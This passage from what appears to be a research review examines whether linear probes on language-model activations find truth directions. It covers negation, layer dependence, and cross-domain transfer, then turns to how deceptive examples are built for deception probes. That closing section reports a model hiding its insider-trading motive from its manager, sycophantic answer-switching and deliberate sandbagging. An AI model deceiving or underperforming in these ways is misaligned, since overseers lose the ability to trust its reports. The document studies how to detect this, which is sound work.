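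If association is the problem, training on statements together with their opposites should help, because association then no longer predicts the label. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities to the training data, accuracy improved, mostly on negated statements about Spanish words, a topic the probe had not seen. Training on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together also improved transfer to other datasets, although neither set contains the word "not". In the two larger models, probes trained on both sets exceeded 95% accuracy on Spanish vocabulary.

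### Do the directions affect the model's answers?

The intervention experiment described earlier addresses this question. Marks and Tegmark gave the model two statements about Spanish words, each labeled "TRUE" or "FALSE", and a third for it to label. They scaled each probe's direction so that adding it would change the average false statement's score on that probe to the average true statement's score.

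Let P be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect of the intervention is

(P for false statements after the change − P for false statements before) / (P for true statements − P for false statements before)

As before, 0 means no effect and 1 means full conversion. The results given earlier were for probes trained only on plain statements about cities, which are in the first row here:

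| Training data | 13B, difference in means | 13B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Cities, plain and negated | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

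Difference in means had the larger effect in every row. When the researchers subtracted the directions to make true statements seem false, difference in means again had the larger effect in every row for the 13B model, but logistic regression did better in three of the five rows for the 70B model.

Adding negated statements about cities to the training data strengthened the effect. But adding "smaller than" statements reduced it from 0.71 to 0.26 in the 13B model, even though the resulting probe classified Spanish vocabulary more accurately. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it.

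The last row is a bigger problem for the claim that the model uses a truth direction, because a direction learned from text probability, without any factual statements, had an effect of 0.70. The experiment used only plain statements about Spanish words, for which truth and probability nearly coincide. It therefore shows that the model's answers depend on these directions, but not whether the directions represent truth or association. Negated statements would be a better test. Adding a truth direction should make "The Spanish word 'uno' does not mean 'one'" seem true, while adding an association direction should make it seem even more clearly false.

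### One direction for truth and one that reverses

Bürger and colleagues separated the two directions explicitly. They took statements on six topics and negated each one by inserting "not". For each statement, let τ be 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and let p be 1 if it is plain and −1 if it is negated. They approximated the activation as

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the average activation for that topic and type of statement. The general truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

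The product τp is 1 for both "Bhopal is in India" and "Bhopal is not in India", because the second statement is both false and negated. The product indicates whether a statement would be true without "not", so t_P fits the description of an association direction.

The researchers estimated t_G and t_P by least squares, which means choosing the vectors that make the total squared error of the approximation as small as possible. They used equal numbers of statements from each dataset. If each dataset also has as many true statements as false ones, the solution is simple. Write Δ_plain for the average true-minus-false difference among plain statements and Δ_neg for the average among negated ones. Then

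t_G = (Δ_plain + Δ_neg) / 4

t_P = (Δ_plain − Δ_neg) / 4

The sum keeps what the two types of statement have in common, and the difference keeps what reverses.

Suppose that, after subtracting μ, activations have two coordinates, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A difference-in-means probe trained only on plain statements points along (1, 2). Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels the second coordinate, so the probe points along (1, 0).

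| Statement | Activation | Score, plain training data | Score, mixed training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Bhopal is in Peru (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Bhopal is not in Peru (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Bhopal is not in India (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained on plain statements gets every negated one backwards because t_P is longer than t_G. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have lengths g and h, the alignment score between the plain and negated differences is

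(g² − h²) / (g² + h²)

which is −0.6 in this example. If t_G were longer, the probe would transfer to negated statements, and with equal lengths it would be at chance. This is Yang and colleagues' formula for two contexts, with t_G as the shared part and t_P as the interaction part.

The model also suggests why Levinstein and Herrmann's extra training data helped so little. If a share q of the training statements are negated, and both types contain as many true statements as false ones, the pooled difference in means is

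2t_G + 2(1 − 2q)t_P

The probe in the example ranks negated statements correctly only when q exceeds 37.5%. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to about 16,000 plain ones, so q was about 3% and t_P kept 93% of its weight. The formula does not exactly describe their classifiers, which were neural networks, but the imbalance was probably part of the problem.

Bürger and colleagues tested both directions on topics they had not used to estimate them. In LLaMA3-8B, the AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both plain and negated statements. The AUROC along t_P was close to 1 for plain statements but close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, LLaMA 2 and Mistral models.

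They also built a classifier that uses t_G together with a separate direction for whether the statement is negated, because the two types of statement need slightly different thresholds. On unseen topics, logistic regression scored highest, with 94.6% against 93.9% for this classifier. They then tested the methods on 104 replies that the model gave in role-played situations, such as an estate agent answering a question about termites. One of the researchers had labeled the replies by hand as lies or honest answers. On these replies, the new classifier was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 90.5% for difference in means and 79% for logistic regression.

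### What remains after removing both directions

Two directions do not account for everything that separates true from false statements. After Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P, new probes could still separate true from false statements about cities, but they failed on other topics, even when the training data included negated statements about cities.

Bürger and colleagues infer that each topic has features of its own that correlate with truth. In the earlier model of a partly shared concept, these would be the private directions v_k. The size of the private part matters too, and their principal component analysis gives a rough idea of it. They averaged the activations of true and false statements within each topic, so that little besides truth-related variation remained. For plain statements on six topics, the first component held about 60% of this variation. If all topics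 have differences of the same length, the earlier formula for the share in the best single direction turns this into an average alignment score:

0.6 = α + (1 − α)/6, so α ≈ 0.52

About half of the squared length of each topic's difference would then be private to that topic. This may be an overestimate, because some of the datasets are small (the one on animals has only 164 statements) and estimation error looks the same as a private direction.

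The remaining features may only correlate with truth, but simple wording cues are unlikely to explain them for statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark chose the false countries so that statements ending in "China", for instance, would not be disproportionately true, and Garg's text-only classifiers performed near chance on this dataset. The features could still reflect a property that the model computes, such as how well a city's name fits the language of a country. That property could help a probe classify plain statements about cities but would be useless for chemical elements.

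Two directions may also not capture all the shared structure. After the two directions were removed, adding statements joined by "and" to the training data made the probe work again on joined statements about other topics. This extra structure accounted for little of the variation, but because of it Bürger and colleagues claim only that truth has at least two dimensions.

### Weaker models or earlier layers?

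*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes the failure on negated statements to the language model rather than the probe. The researchers trained four types of probe on plain statements about one topic and tested them on the negated versions. They counted transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Models | Layers tested | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 12 and 13 | 0 |
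| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 13 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 12 and 13 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 33 | 6 |

More capable models did better, and among models at least as capable as the chat version of Llama-2-13B, the choice of probe made little difference. The researchers conclude that only capable models represent truth consistently across negation. But they count a probe as successful even if its AUROC is just above 0.5, which would make it almost useless.

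The researchers also tested each model at only one layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the variation within each class. For Llama-2-7B, this measure had a clear peak only for Spanish vocabulary, so that layer may have been a poor choice for the other topics.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that a probe's performance on negated statements can depend heavily on the layer. They trained linear probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4. On the negated versions, their AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10 but recovered in the middle layers.

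The balance between t_P and t_G changed over the same layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G was ahead. If the directions are perpendicular and these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, the alignment score between plain and negated statements at layer 7 is

(0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38) ≈ −0.58

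A moderately negative score like −0.58 can make a probe rank false negated statements above true ones almost every time. For example, if a difference-in-means probe is used and the true and false negated statements are 6 standard deviations apart, the AUROC would be Φ(−0.58 × 6/√2), which is less than 0.01.

Poulis and colleagues say that probes in these early layers mainly capture whether a sentence is negated. This can't be the whole explanation, because a probe that only detected "not" would give all negated statements similar scores and have an AUROC near 0.5. An AUROC near 0 requires a feature that scores false negated statements higher than true ones, as association does.

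They also argue that the two-dimensional structure Bürger and colleagues found at layer 12 is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth. Their measurements support this for Llama-3.1-8B. The structure could still be common across models if they go through a similar stage.

### Truth that the model has to compute

Even in middle and late layers, probes do not transfer equally well to every kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements about cities transferred well to negated statements and to pairs of statements joined by "and", but much less well to counting statements.

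A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained more information than the transferred probe could detect. The difficulty began with lists of three cities. With two cities, the model can often check each one separately without counting.

Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, worked better on a new subject than on longer calculations. It had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple, negated and joined statements about cities, but did much worse on sums with two or three operations. However, the extra operations also made the statements longer, and the researchers did not check whether the models could answer the questions correctly.

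The prompt can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct and ended the prompt with "Answer:", the truth directions for simple statements about cities became almost perpendicular to the directions found without instructions. When they asked the question but left out "Answer:", the directions stayed close to the originals. Researchers who claim that truth has one direction therefore need to specify the prompt as well as the layer.

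### Which claims are compatible?

Levinstein and Herrmann were probably right that their classifiers relied on something other than truth, but the activations may still contain a truth direction. In plain statements, τ and τp are always equal, so a probe trained only on them cannot separate t_G from t_P, however flexible it is. Adding negated statements makes the two distinguishable, which is why Bürger and colleagues could find a direction that works for both types at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B.

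This also limits the claim that the inconsistency lies in the model. A probe trained on plain statements can fail even if the model represents truth consistently along t_G, because the model may also have a strong association direction. The failure then depends on both the model and the choice of training data.

The model and the layer could both matter, because a more capable model might develop a strong t_G at an earlier layer. But some of the differences in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* may come from the layers it tested. It used layer 13 of Llama-2-13B, close to where Marks and Tegmark found the plain and negated directions perpendicular. It used layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, where t_G and t_P are about equally strong. At such layers the alignment score is near 0, so small differences between topics could decide which AUROCs exceed 0.5. Poulis and colleagues also found good transfer from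 plain to negated statements about cities in all four of their models, including one with 2 billion parameters. Testing Llama-2-7B at every layer would show whether it lacks a consistent truth direction or develops one later.

Levinstein and Herrmann's results do not easily fit the layer explanation. They tested layers 52 to 60 of LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model, far beyond the early layers where Poulis and colleagues found the reversal, and accuracy on negated statements was still mostly below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann's model was older, and they read activations at the last word instead of the full stop, though they report that this made little difference in early tests. Running linear probes on the same statements at every layer of LLaMA 30B would show whether t_P stays dominant in that model or whether the neural-network classifiers caused the failure in late layers.

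## Do different kinds of truth share one direction?

The experiments on negation mostly used simple facts about the world. But a statement can also be true by definition, by logic or within a work of fiction, and an answer can be right because the model recalled a fact or because it calculated correctly. Some researchers have concluded that language models use separate directions for different kinds of truth. Others think that models have both general truth directions and ones specific to certain kinds of truth.

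Part of the disagreement arises because the probes predict different things. Some predict whether text the researcher supplies is true, while others predict whether the model's own answer is correct. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may represent that answer as true, so a probe can detect the mistake only through signs of uncertainty or weak knowledge. Those signs could differ between tasks even if truth had a single direction.

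### The case for separate directions

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to detect errors in the answers of four models. They used ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. At those tokens, the probes for Mistral-7B-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia questions and 0.92 on mathematics problems.

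The researchers then tested the probes on datasets they had not been trained on. They scored transfer as the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a reversed ranking also counted as success. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the measure cannot fall below 0.5.

Probes trained on one task and tested on another did about as well as a baseline that used only the probabilities the model gave to its answer tokens. They rarely beat it, except between some tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of trivia questions or two tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many "skill-specific" encodings of truthfulness and no universal one.

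Their comparison shows that a transferred probe has little practical advantage, but it does not rule out a shared direction, because two detectors can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. A more direct test would combine the probe's score with the baseline's and check whether the combination beats the baseline alone.

Other evidence suggests that signals close to the model's output transfer better than ordinary probes. The detector in *TriLens* (2026) measures how uncertain the model's provisional next-token predictions are at every layer. When trained on one of four benchmarks and tested on another, it had an average AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.678 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. It also did better on the benchmarks it was trained on (0.907 against 0.778), so only part of its lead comes from better transfer.

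In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) looked for a geometric reason why error detectors fail to transfer. They trained linear probes on seven tasks: three on general knowledge, two on mathematics, one on reading comprehension and one on biology. Another language model judged which answers were correct. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge tasks but mostly failed to transfer between those tasks and biology or mathematics.

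Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the best-aligned pair, both trained on general knowledge, exceeded 0.7. Azizian and colleagues call the low values "near-orthogonal", but a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.4 would show considerable overlap.

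The researchers also trained sparse probes, which use as few coordinates as possible. For most pairs of tasks, less than 15% of the coordinates overlapped. This is weaker evidence against a shared direction than it seems. If two coordinates always have the same value, a mathematics probe might use only one of them and a biology probe only the other. The probes would share no coordinates, but their scores would match on every answer.

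A stronger piece of evidence comes from an attempt to rebuild each task's probe out of the other six:

w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₆w₆

The researchers used labeled answers from the target task to find the best weights α, but the result was still worse than a probe trained directly on that task, so part of the useful direction lay outside the span of the other six. Tasks therefore have private directions, but they could also share one. In the earlier model of a partly shared concept, with a = 2, b = 6 and σ = 1, an equal mixture of six probes would be right 74% of the time on a new task, compared with 99.9% for the task's own probe.

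*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found poor transfer even when the researchers supplied the answers. They trained probes on correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. On new TruthfulQA questions, the best probes for 11 models had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97. They then tested probes from eight of the models on science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and claims to verify (FEVER). Averaged over these three datasets, the AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model.

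The transferred probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a fourth dataset, HaluEval, but new probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98. The absolute cosine similarity between the old and new directions was only 0.08. Cho and colleagues infer that HaluEval contains a correctness signal in a different direction.

The HaluEval signal may not reflect correctness. The smallest model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, reached 0.977 on HaluEval but only 0.579 on the science questions and 0.546 on the common-sense questions. A model this weak is unlikely to know nearly all the answers, so HaluEval probably contains an easy cue to the label. A text-only baseline would help check this.

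Cho and colleagues also claim that the correctness signal in TruthfulQA has 2 to 8 dimensions, because probes worked best when restricted to that many. As with Kumar's deception probes, the number of dimensions that works best for a probe doesn't show how many directions truth uses. In a separate test, they swapped parts of the activations between correct and incorrect answers and checked whether a classifier's prediction changed. AUROC peaked at between one and five dimensions, but the AUROC with one dimension was never more than 0.011 below the peak. These results are compatible with a single correctness direction within TruthfulQA.

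### The case for general and specific directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from a direction that works in all domains to directions that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain would then mix general and specific directions, and it could transfer poorly because it gives too little weight to the general one.

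To test this, the researchers built a dataset of five kinds of truth:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a = c. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. |
| Ethical | The model correctly judges whether a described action is wrong. |

A language model wrote the statements for the first four kinds and false versions of them. Some false versions inserted "not", while others changed a number or name, so no single wording cue identified them all. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

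In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and transferred well among all five kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. Such transfer would be unlikely if each kind had an entirely separate direction, although the five kinds could still share a confound, such as how familiar or plausible a statement is.

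Transfer failed for two kinds of lying, where the AUROC of probes trained on the five kinds of truth was about 0.55.

One was sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favored a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they labeled the new answer a lie. In the honest examples, the expert favored the model's original answer. The model agreed with the expert in both cases, so agreement alone could not distinguish lies from honest answers.

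But the model may sometimes have been persuaded instead of lying. It switched answers in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it had been less confident in its original answer. If it came to represent the expert's answer as true, a truth probe should not flag that answer. The researchers filtered the examples by the model's original confidence or correctness and got similar results, but neither filter shows what the model represented as true after reading the expert's message.

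The other kind was expectation-inverted lying. The researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and gave it true and false statements as its replies. A true statement broke this instruction, so they labeled it a lie, and they labeled a false one honest. A probe that tracked only literal truth would get these labels backwards and score near 0. The probes scored about 0.55, which suggests that they responded partly to literal truth and partly to what the instruction called for. Von Klinski and colleagues' test of compliance separates the same two properties, and a probe trained on data that varied them independently scored perfectly on it.

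The probe with the AUROC of about 0.28 mentioned earlier was trained on these inverted examples, and it had probably learned in part to treat literally true statements as lies. The changed labels could cause this reversal even if the model's truth direction stayed the same.

When the researchers trained one probe on all domains together, it did well on every one. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on single domains had not found it. Because this probe also did well on the inverted examples, its direction cannot represent only literal truth.

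### A cosine that takes the data into account

The researchers also questioned whether low cosines between probes are good evidence of separate directions. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 coordinates, but in these datasets they varied mostly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes with very different weights along the remaining directions can have a low cosine and still give similar scores, because the activations hardly vary there.

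The covariance-weighted cosine, also known as the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, corrects for this:

weighted cosine = w_A·Σw_B / (√(w_A·Σw_A) × √(w_B·Σw_B))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If all coordinates varied equally and independently, the formula would give the ordinary cosine.

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is

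(4 − 0.09) / (4 + 0.09) ≈ 0.96

The probes rank almost all examples the same way, because nearly all the variation is in the first coordinate.

For each pair of domains, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared the weighted cosine and the ordinary cosine with the AUROC of a probe trained on one domain and tested on the other. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In simulations with five kinds of data, the weighted cosine explained at least 95% of the variation, while the ordinary cosine explained between 1% and 55%.

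The formula suggests why the weighted cosine works so well. Its numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between the scores. One probe was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so its scores can almost stand in for the labels. The correlation then measures how closely the transferred probe's scores follow the labels, which is also what AUROC measures.

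We can make the link explicit if we assume that the better probe's scores match the labels exactly, that the classes are equally common, and that the transferred probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in each class. If ρ is the weighted cosine, then

AUROC = Φ(√2 ρ / √(1 − ρ²))

Weighted cosines of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give AUROCs of 0.50, 0.64, 0.79 and 0.95. These points lie close to a straight line, which may account for the nearly linear relationship that the researchers observed and left for future theoretical work to explain.

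The weighted cosine is therefore more useful for explaining transfer after the fact than for predicting it, because computing it requires a probe trained with labels from the new domain. A high value also doesn't show that the probes track truth, since two probes that rely on the same confound will have correlated scores too.

The ordinary cosine between two probes only partly predicts how well one transfers to the other's task, which weakens the geometric argument for separate directions. In Azizian and colleagues' experiment, it explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a transferred probe lost relative to the task's own probe. On HaluEval, the old and new probes had a cosine of 0.08, which is close to unrelated, yet the old probe's AUROC was as low as 0.18, far below the roughly 0.5 that unrelated scores would give. This doesn't cast doubt on the transfer failures themselves,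 which the researchers measured directly.

### Removing directions in stages

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses stratified iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to look for general and specific directions. INLP repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction from the activations. The stratified version does this first on all domains together, then on smaller groups of domains, and finally on each domain alone.

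The accuracy of the first direction from all domains ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test of deception about insider trading. Later directions also worked across domains. After the researchers removed the shared directions, most of the remaining ones were accurate in their own domain but close to chance elsewhere.

INLP can find several general truth directions even if truth moves activations in only one. In the earlier example with two coordinates, truth moved activations along (1, 0), sentence length varied along (1, 1), and logistic regression found the direction (1, −1). If we remove that direction, true statements still have a higher average than false ones along (1, 1), so a second probe can find a noisier truth direction.

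The final stage shows that each domain has something of its own, as Bürger and colleagues found for cities. But it cannot show whether the direction removed earlier was truly shared. In the model of a partly shared concept, suppose we remove the difference in means over all K domains. Domain k's remaining difference is

b·v_k − (b/K)(v₁ + … + v_K)

The remaining probes do not depend on a, the size of the shared part, so they would look the same whether the domains shared a great deal or nothing. The researchers used logistic regression, so this result may not hold exactly for their data.

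They also erased one kind of truth at a time with LEACE and retrained the probes. Probes for the erased kind fell to an AUROC of about 0.5, while probes for the other kinds remained nearly perfect when tested on the kind they were trained on. Probes trained on one remaining kind still worked on another in some cases but not in others, depending on which kind had been erased.

This selective pattern is better evidence for directions that some domains share but others don't. If all domains shared one direction equally and their domain-specific parts were equally large, erasing one domain would affect transfer between all the others equally. The researchers then fitted a model in which any group of domains could share directions. It assigned most of the shared structure to groups of three to six domains, such as ethical, definitional and logical truth. The fit only summarizes the transfer results,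 because it assumes that AUROC rises in proportion to how much two domains share.

### Specific directions steer better

Next, the researchers tested which directions affect a model's answers. They used 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Then they added a fixed multiple of a direction inside layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the change in

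log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%. The effects were largest when the model already strongly favored the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11) and very small when it favored the wrong one. Steering therefore changed the model's confidence more than its choice of answer. Comparing these effects with those of random directions of the same length would show how meaningful such small changes are.

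Cho and colleagues found a clearer effect within a single domain. They estimated a direction from 200 TruthfulQA questions and used it to steer Qwen2-7B on the other 617. The error rate fell from 61% at the strongest negative setting to 52% at the strongest positive setting. Steering along random or perpendicular directions changed it by less than one percentage point. They did not test whether the steering also works on other datasets.

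The general direction may have performed poorly because of the choice of questions. The questions test factual knowledge, as did many of the datasets used to find the specific directions, while the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lying. The sycophancy direction lowered the difference even more than the general one did.

As another explanation, the researchers suggest that the general direction may be a sum (superposition) of specific directions, and that only the specific ones may affect the answers. This alone doesn't explain the negative effect, because the effects of small changes roughly add up, so a sum of helpful directions should also help. The researchers also removed the general direction first, which made the specific directions they tested perpendicular to it. So the general direction cannot be a sum of the tested directions, although it could be a sum of the domains'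 original directions.

### Can a probe work in every domain without a shared direction?

If the general direction is such a sum, the success of joint training does not show that the domains share anything. To see why, set a = 0 in the model of a partly shared concept, so that each domain's truth direction is perpendicular to all the others. With b = 6 and σ = 1, the earlier accuracy formula gives these results for a difference-in-means probe trained on all domains together:

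| Training domains | Accuracy on each of them | AUROC on each of them | Accuracy on a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 91% | 0.97 | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 0.91 | 50% |

With five domains, a probe that merely adds up private directions therefore gets 91% right in each of them and 50% in a sixth.

The joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* was trained on ten domains and tested on new examples from the same ten. If the classes were further apart, a sum of private directions could score even higher than in the table. With b = 10 and ten domains, for example, its AUROC would be 0.99.

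This objection does not apply equally to all ten domains. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth transfer to the others, which they could not do if the directions were all perpendicular, so those five kinds have something in common. Pairwise transfer was poor for sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, so joint training is the main evidence that they share a direction with the rest. But the joint probe's direction could be the sum of one for factual truth and a separate one for each kind of lying.

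Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as one made by adding up the weights of seven separate probes. This result fits perpendicular directions and a single shared direction equally well. If all seven probes pointed the same way, their sum would point that way too, and joint training would find the same direction. Azizian and colleagues take the result as evidence that the directions are perpendicular, because they expect overlapping directions to interfere with each other, but overlap interferes only if the directions partly oppose each other.

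### What happens when researchers leave out a whole domain?

A probe that sums perpendicular directions, each specific to one domain, fails on any domain that was not in its training data. Leaving out a whole domain therefore tests for a shared direction, which joint training on every domain cannot do. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* does not report this test for its joint probe, but the other two groups of researchers ran it on their own tasks and got conflicting results.

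Azizian and colleagues trained a linear probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh. Whichever task they left out, the probe did substantially worse than one trained on that task. A more flexible classifier, which chose among 16 small neural networks, did no better than the linear probe on the left-out task. Thresholds for accepting answers were also unreliable on new tasks. The goal was to accept at most 30% of wrong answers, but the default threshold accepted 34% on average and 69% at the 80th percentile. The most cautious method lowered the average to 9% but accepted only 24% of correct answers.

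Cho and colleagues trained probes on three datasets and tested them on a fourth. The table compares these probes with probes trained on TruthfulQA alone. The values are AUROCs averaged over the science, common-sense and FEVER datasets.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
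| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |

In the five larger models, all instruction-tuned (trained to follow instructions), the probes did much better than chance on a dataset they had not been trained on. A sum of perpendicular private directions cannot explain this. But some of the gains are uncertain. For Qwen2-1.5B, the paper's separate results for the three datasets average 0.65 instead of 0.53, and Mistral-7B's transfer scores had a standard deviation of about 0.20.

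The shared signal could also be the model's confidence in an answer. When Qwen2-7B was asked whether an answer was correct, the probability it gave to "yes" had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.95 on the same three datasets, but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit confident mistakes. The average in the table doesn't include any test with TruthfulQA held out from training. Training a joint probe on the other three datasets and testing it on TruthfulQA would test whether the shared direction still works when confidence is misleading.

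Differences between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results. Azizian and colleagues included biology and mathematics, while all of Cho and colleagues' tasks were questions or claims about general knowledge, science or common sense. Cho and colleagues also restricted their probes to the five directions most related to the labels. For Qwen2-7B, this raised the score of probes trained on TruthfulQA and tested on the science questions from 0.50 to 0.64.

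Perhaps the most important difference is that Cho and colleagues supplied the answers, while Azizian and colleagues used the model's own. In a separate test on common-sense questions, a detector for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on answers the model had chosen. Testing both kinds of answers with the same tasks and model would show how much of the disagreement this difference explains.

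Neither experiment included lies. The closest evidence comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth and tested them on sycophantic lying. It compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with chat models, which were trained further to act as assistants.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
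| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |

These AUROCs suggest that sycophantic lying shares something with the other domains, especially in the base models. The researchers argue that training as an assistant moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison does not establish that this shift causes the sycophancy. For the Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only with stronger regularisation.

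To test the general direction properly, a researcher would train a probe on nine of the ten domains, test it on the tenth, and repeat this with different numbers of training domains. If sycophantic lying shares a direction with the other domains, its AUROC should rise as training domains are added, because the parts specific to each domain cancel out. If the joint probe is only a sum of domain-specific directions, adding domains should not help. The researcher should also hold out related domains together, since training on definitional statements, for example, could make up for leaving out empirical or fictional ones. The result for expectation-inverted lying also depends on the labels, because a direction for literal truth should get the current labels backwards, while a direction for honesty should get them right.

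## Do deception probes detect deception or the way the examples were made?

A false statement about a city is easy to write, but it is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Researchers rarely find existing examples of such lies, so they produce them, usually by telling the model to deceive. The deceptive examples then include this instruction on every topic, so a probe that detects only the instruction will still pass when tested on a topic left out of its training.

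### How researchers produce deceptive examples

In instructed lying, the model answers the same questions after being told to be honest and after being told to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built such a dataset from trivia questions, with 64 honest prompts and 64 lie-inducing prompts. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the answer. Half of the lie-inducing prompts also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged.

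*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) varies the instructions more systematically. Sixteen pairs of honest and dishonest prompts each target one kind of deception, such as a bluff or a forgery, and seven control pairs target behaviour that isn't deceptive. Another 34 pairs change only the framing, for example by describing honesty as part of the model's identity or as part of its role.

In role-play examples, the model plays a character with a reason to deceive someone. In insider-trading scenarios, the model has a motive to lie but no instruction to do so. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024) had a model act as a stock trader and gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip and then hid its reason for the trade from its manager.

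Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. Kumar looked for questions that Gemma 3 models answered correctly when told to be honest and wrongly when told to underperform. He tried up to 2,000 questions per model and found at most one usable example for each.

### Probes trained on instructions

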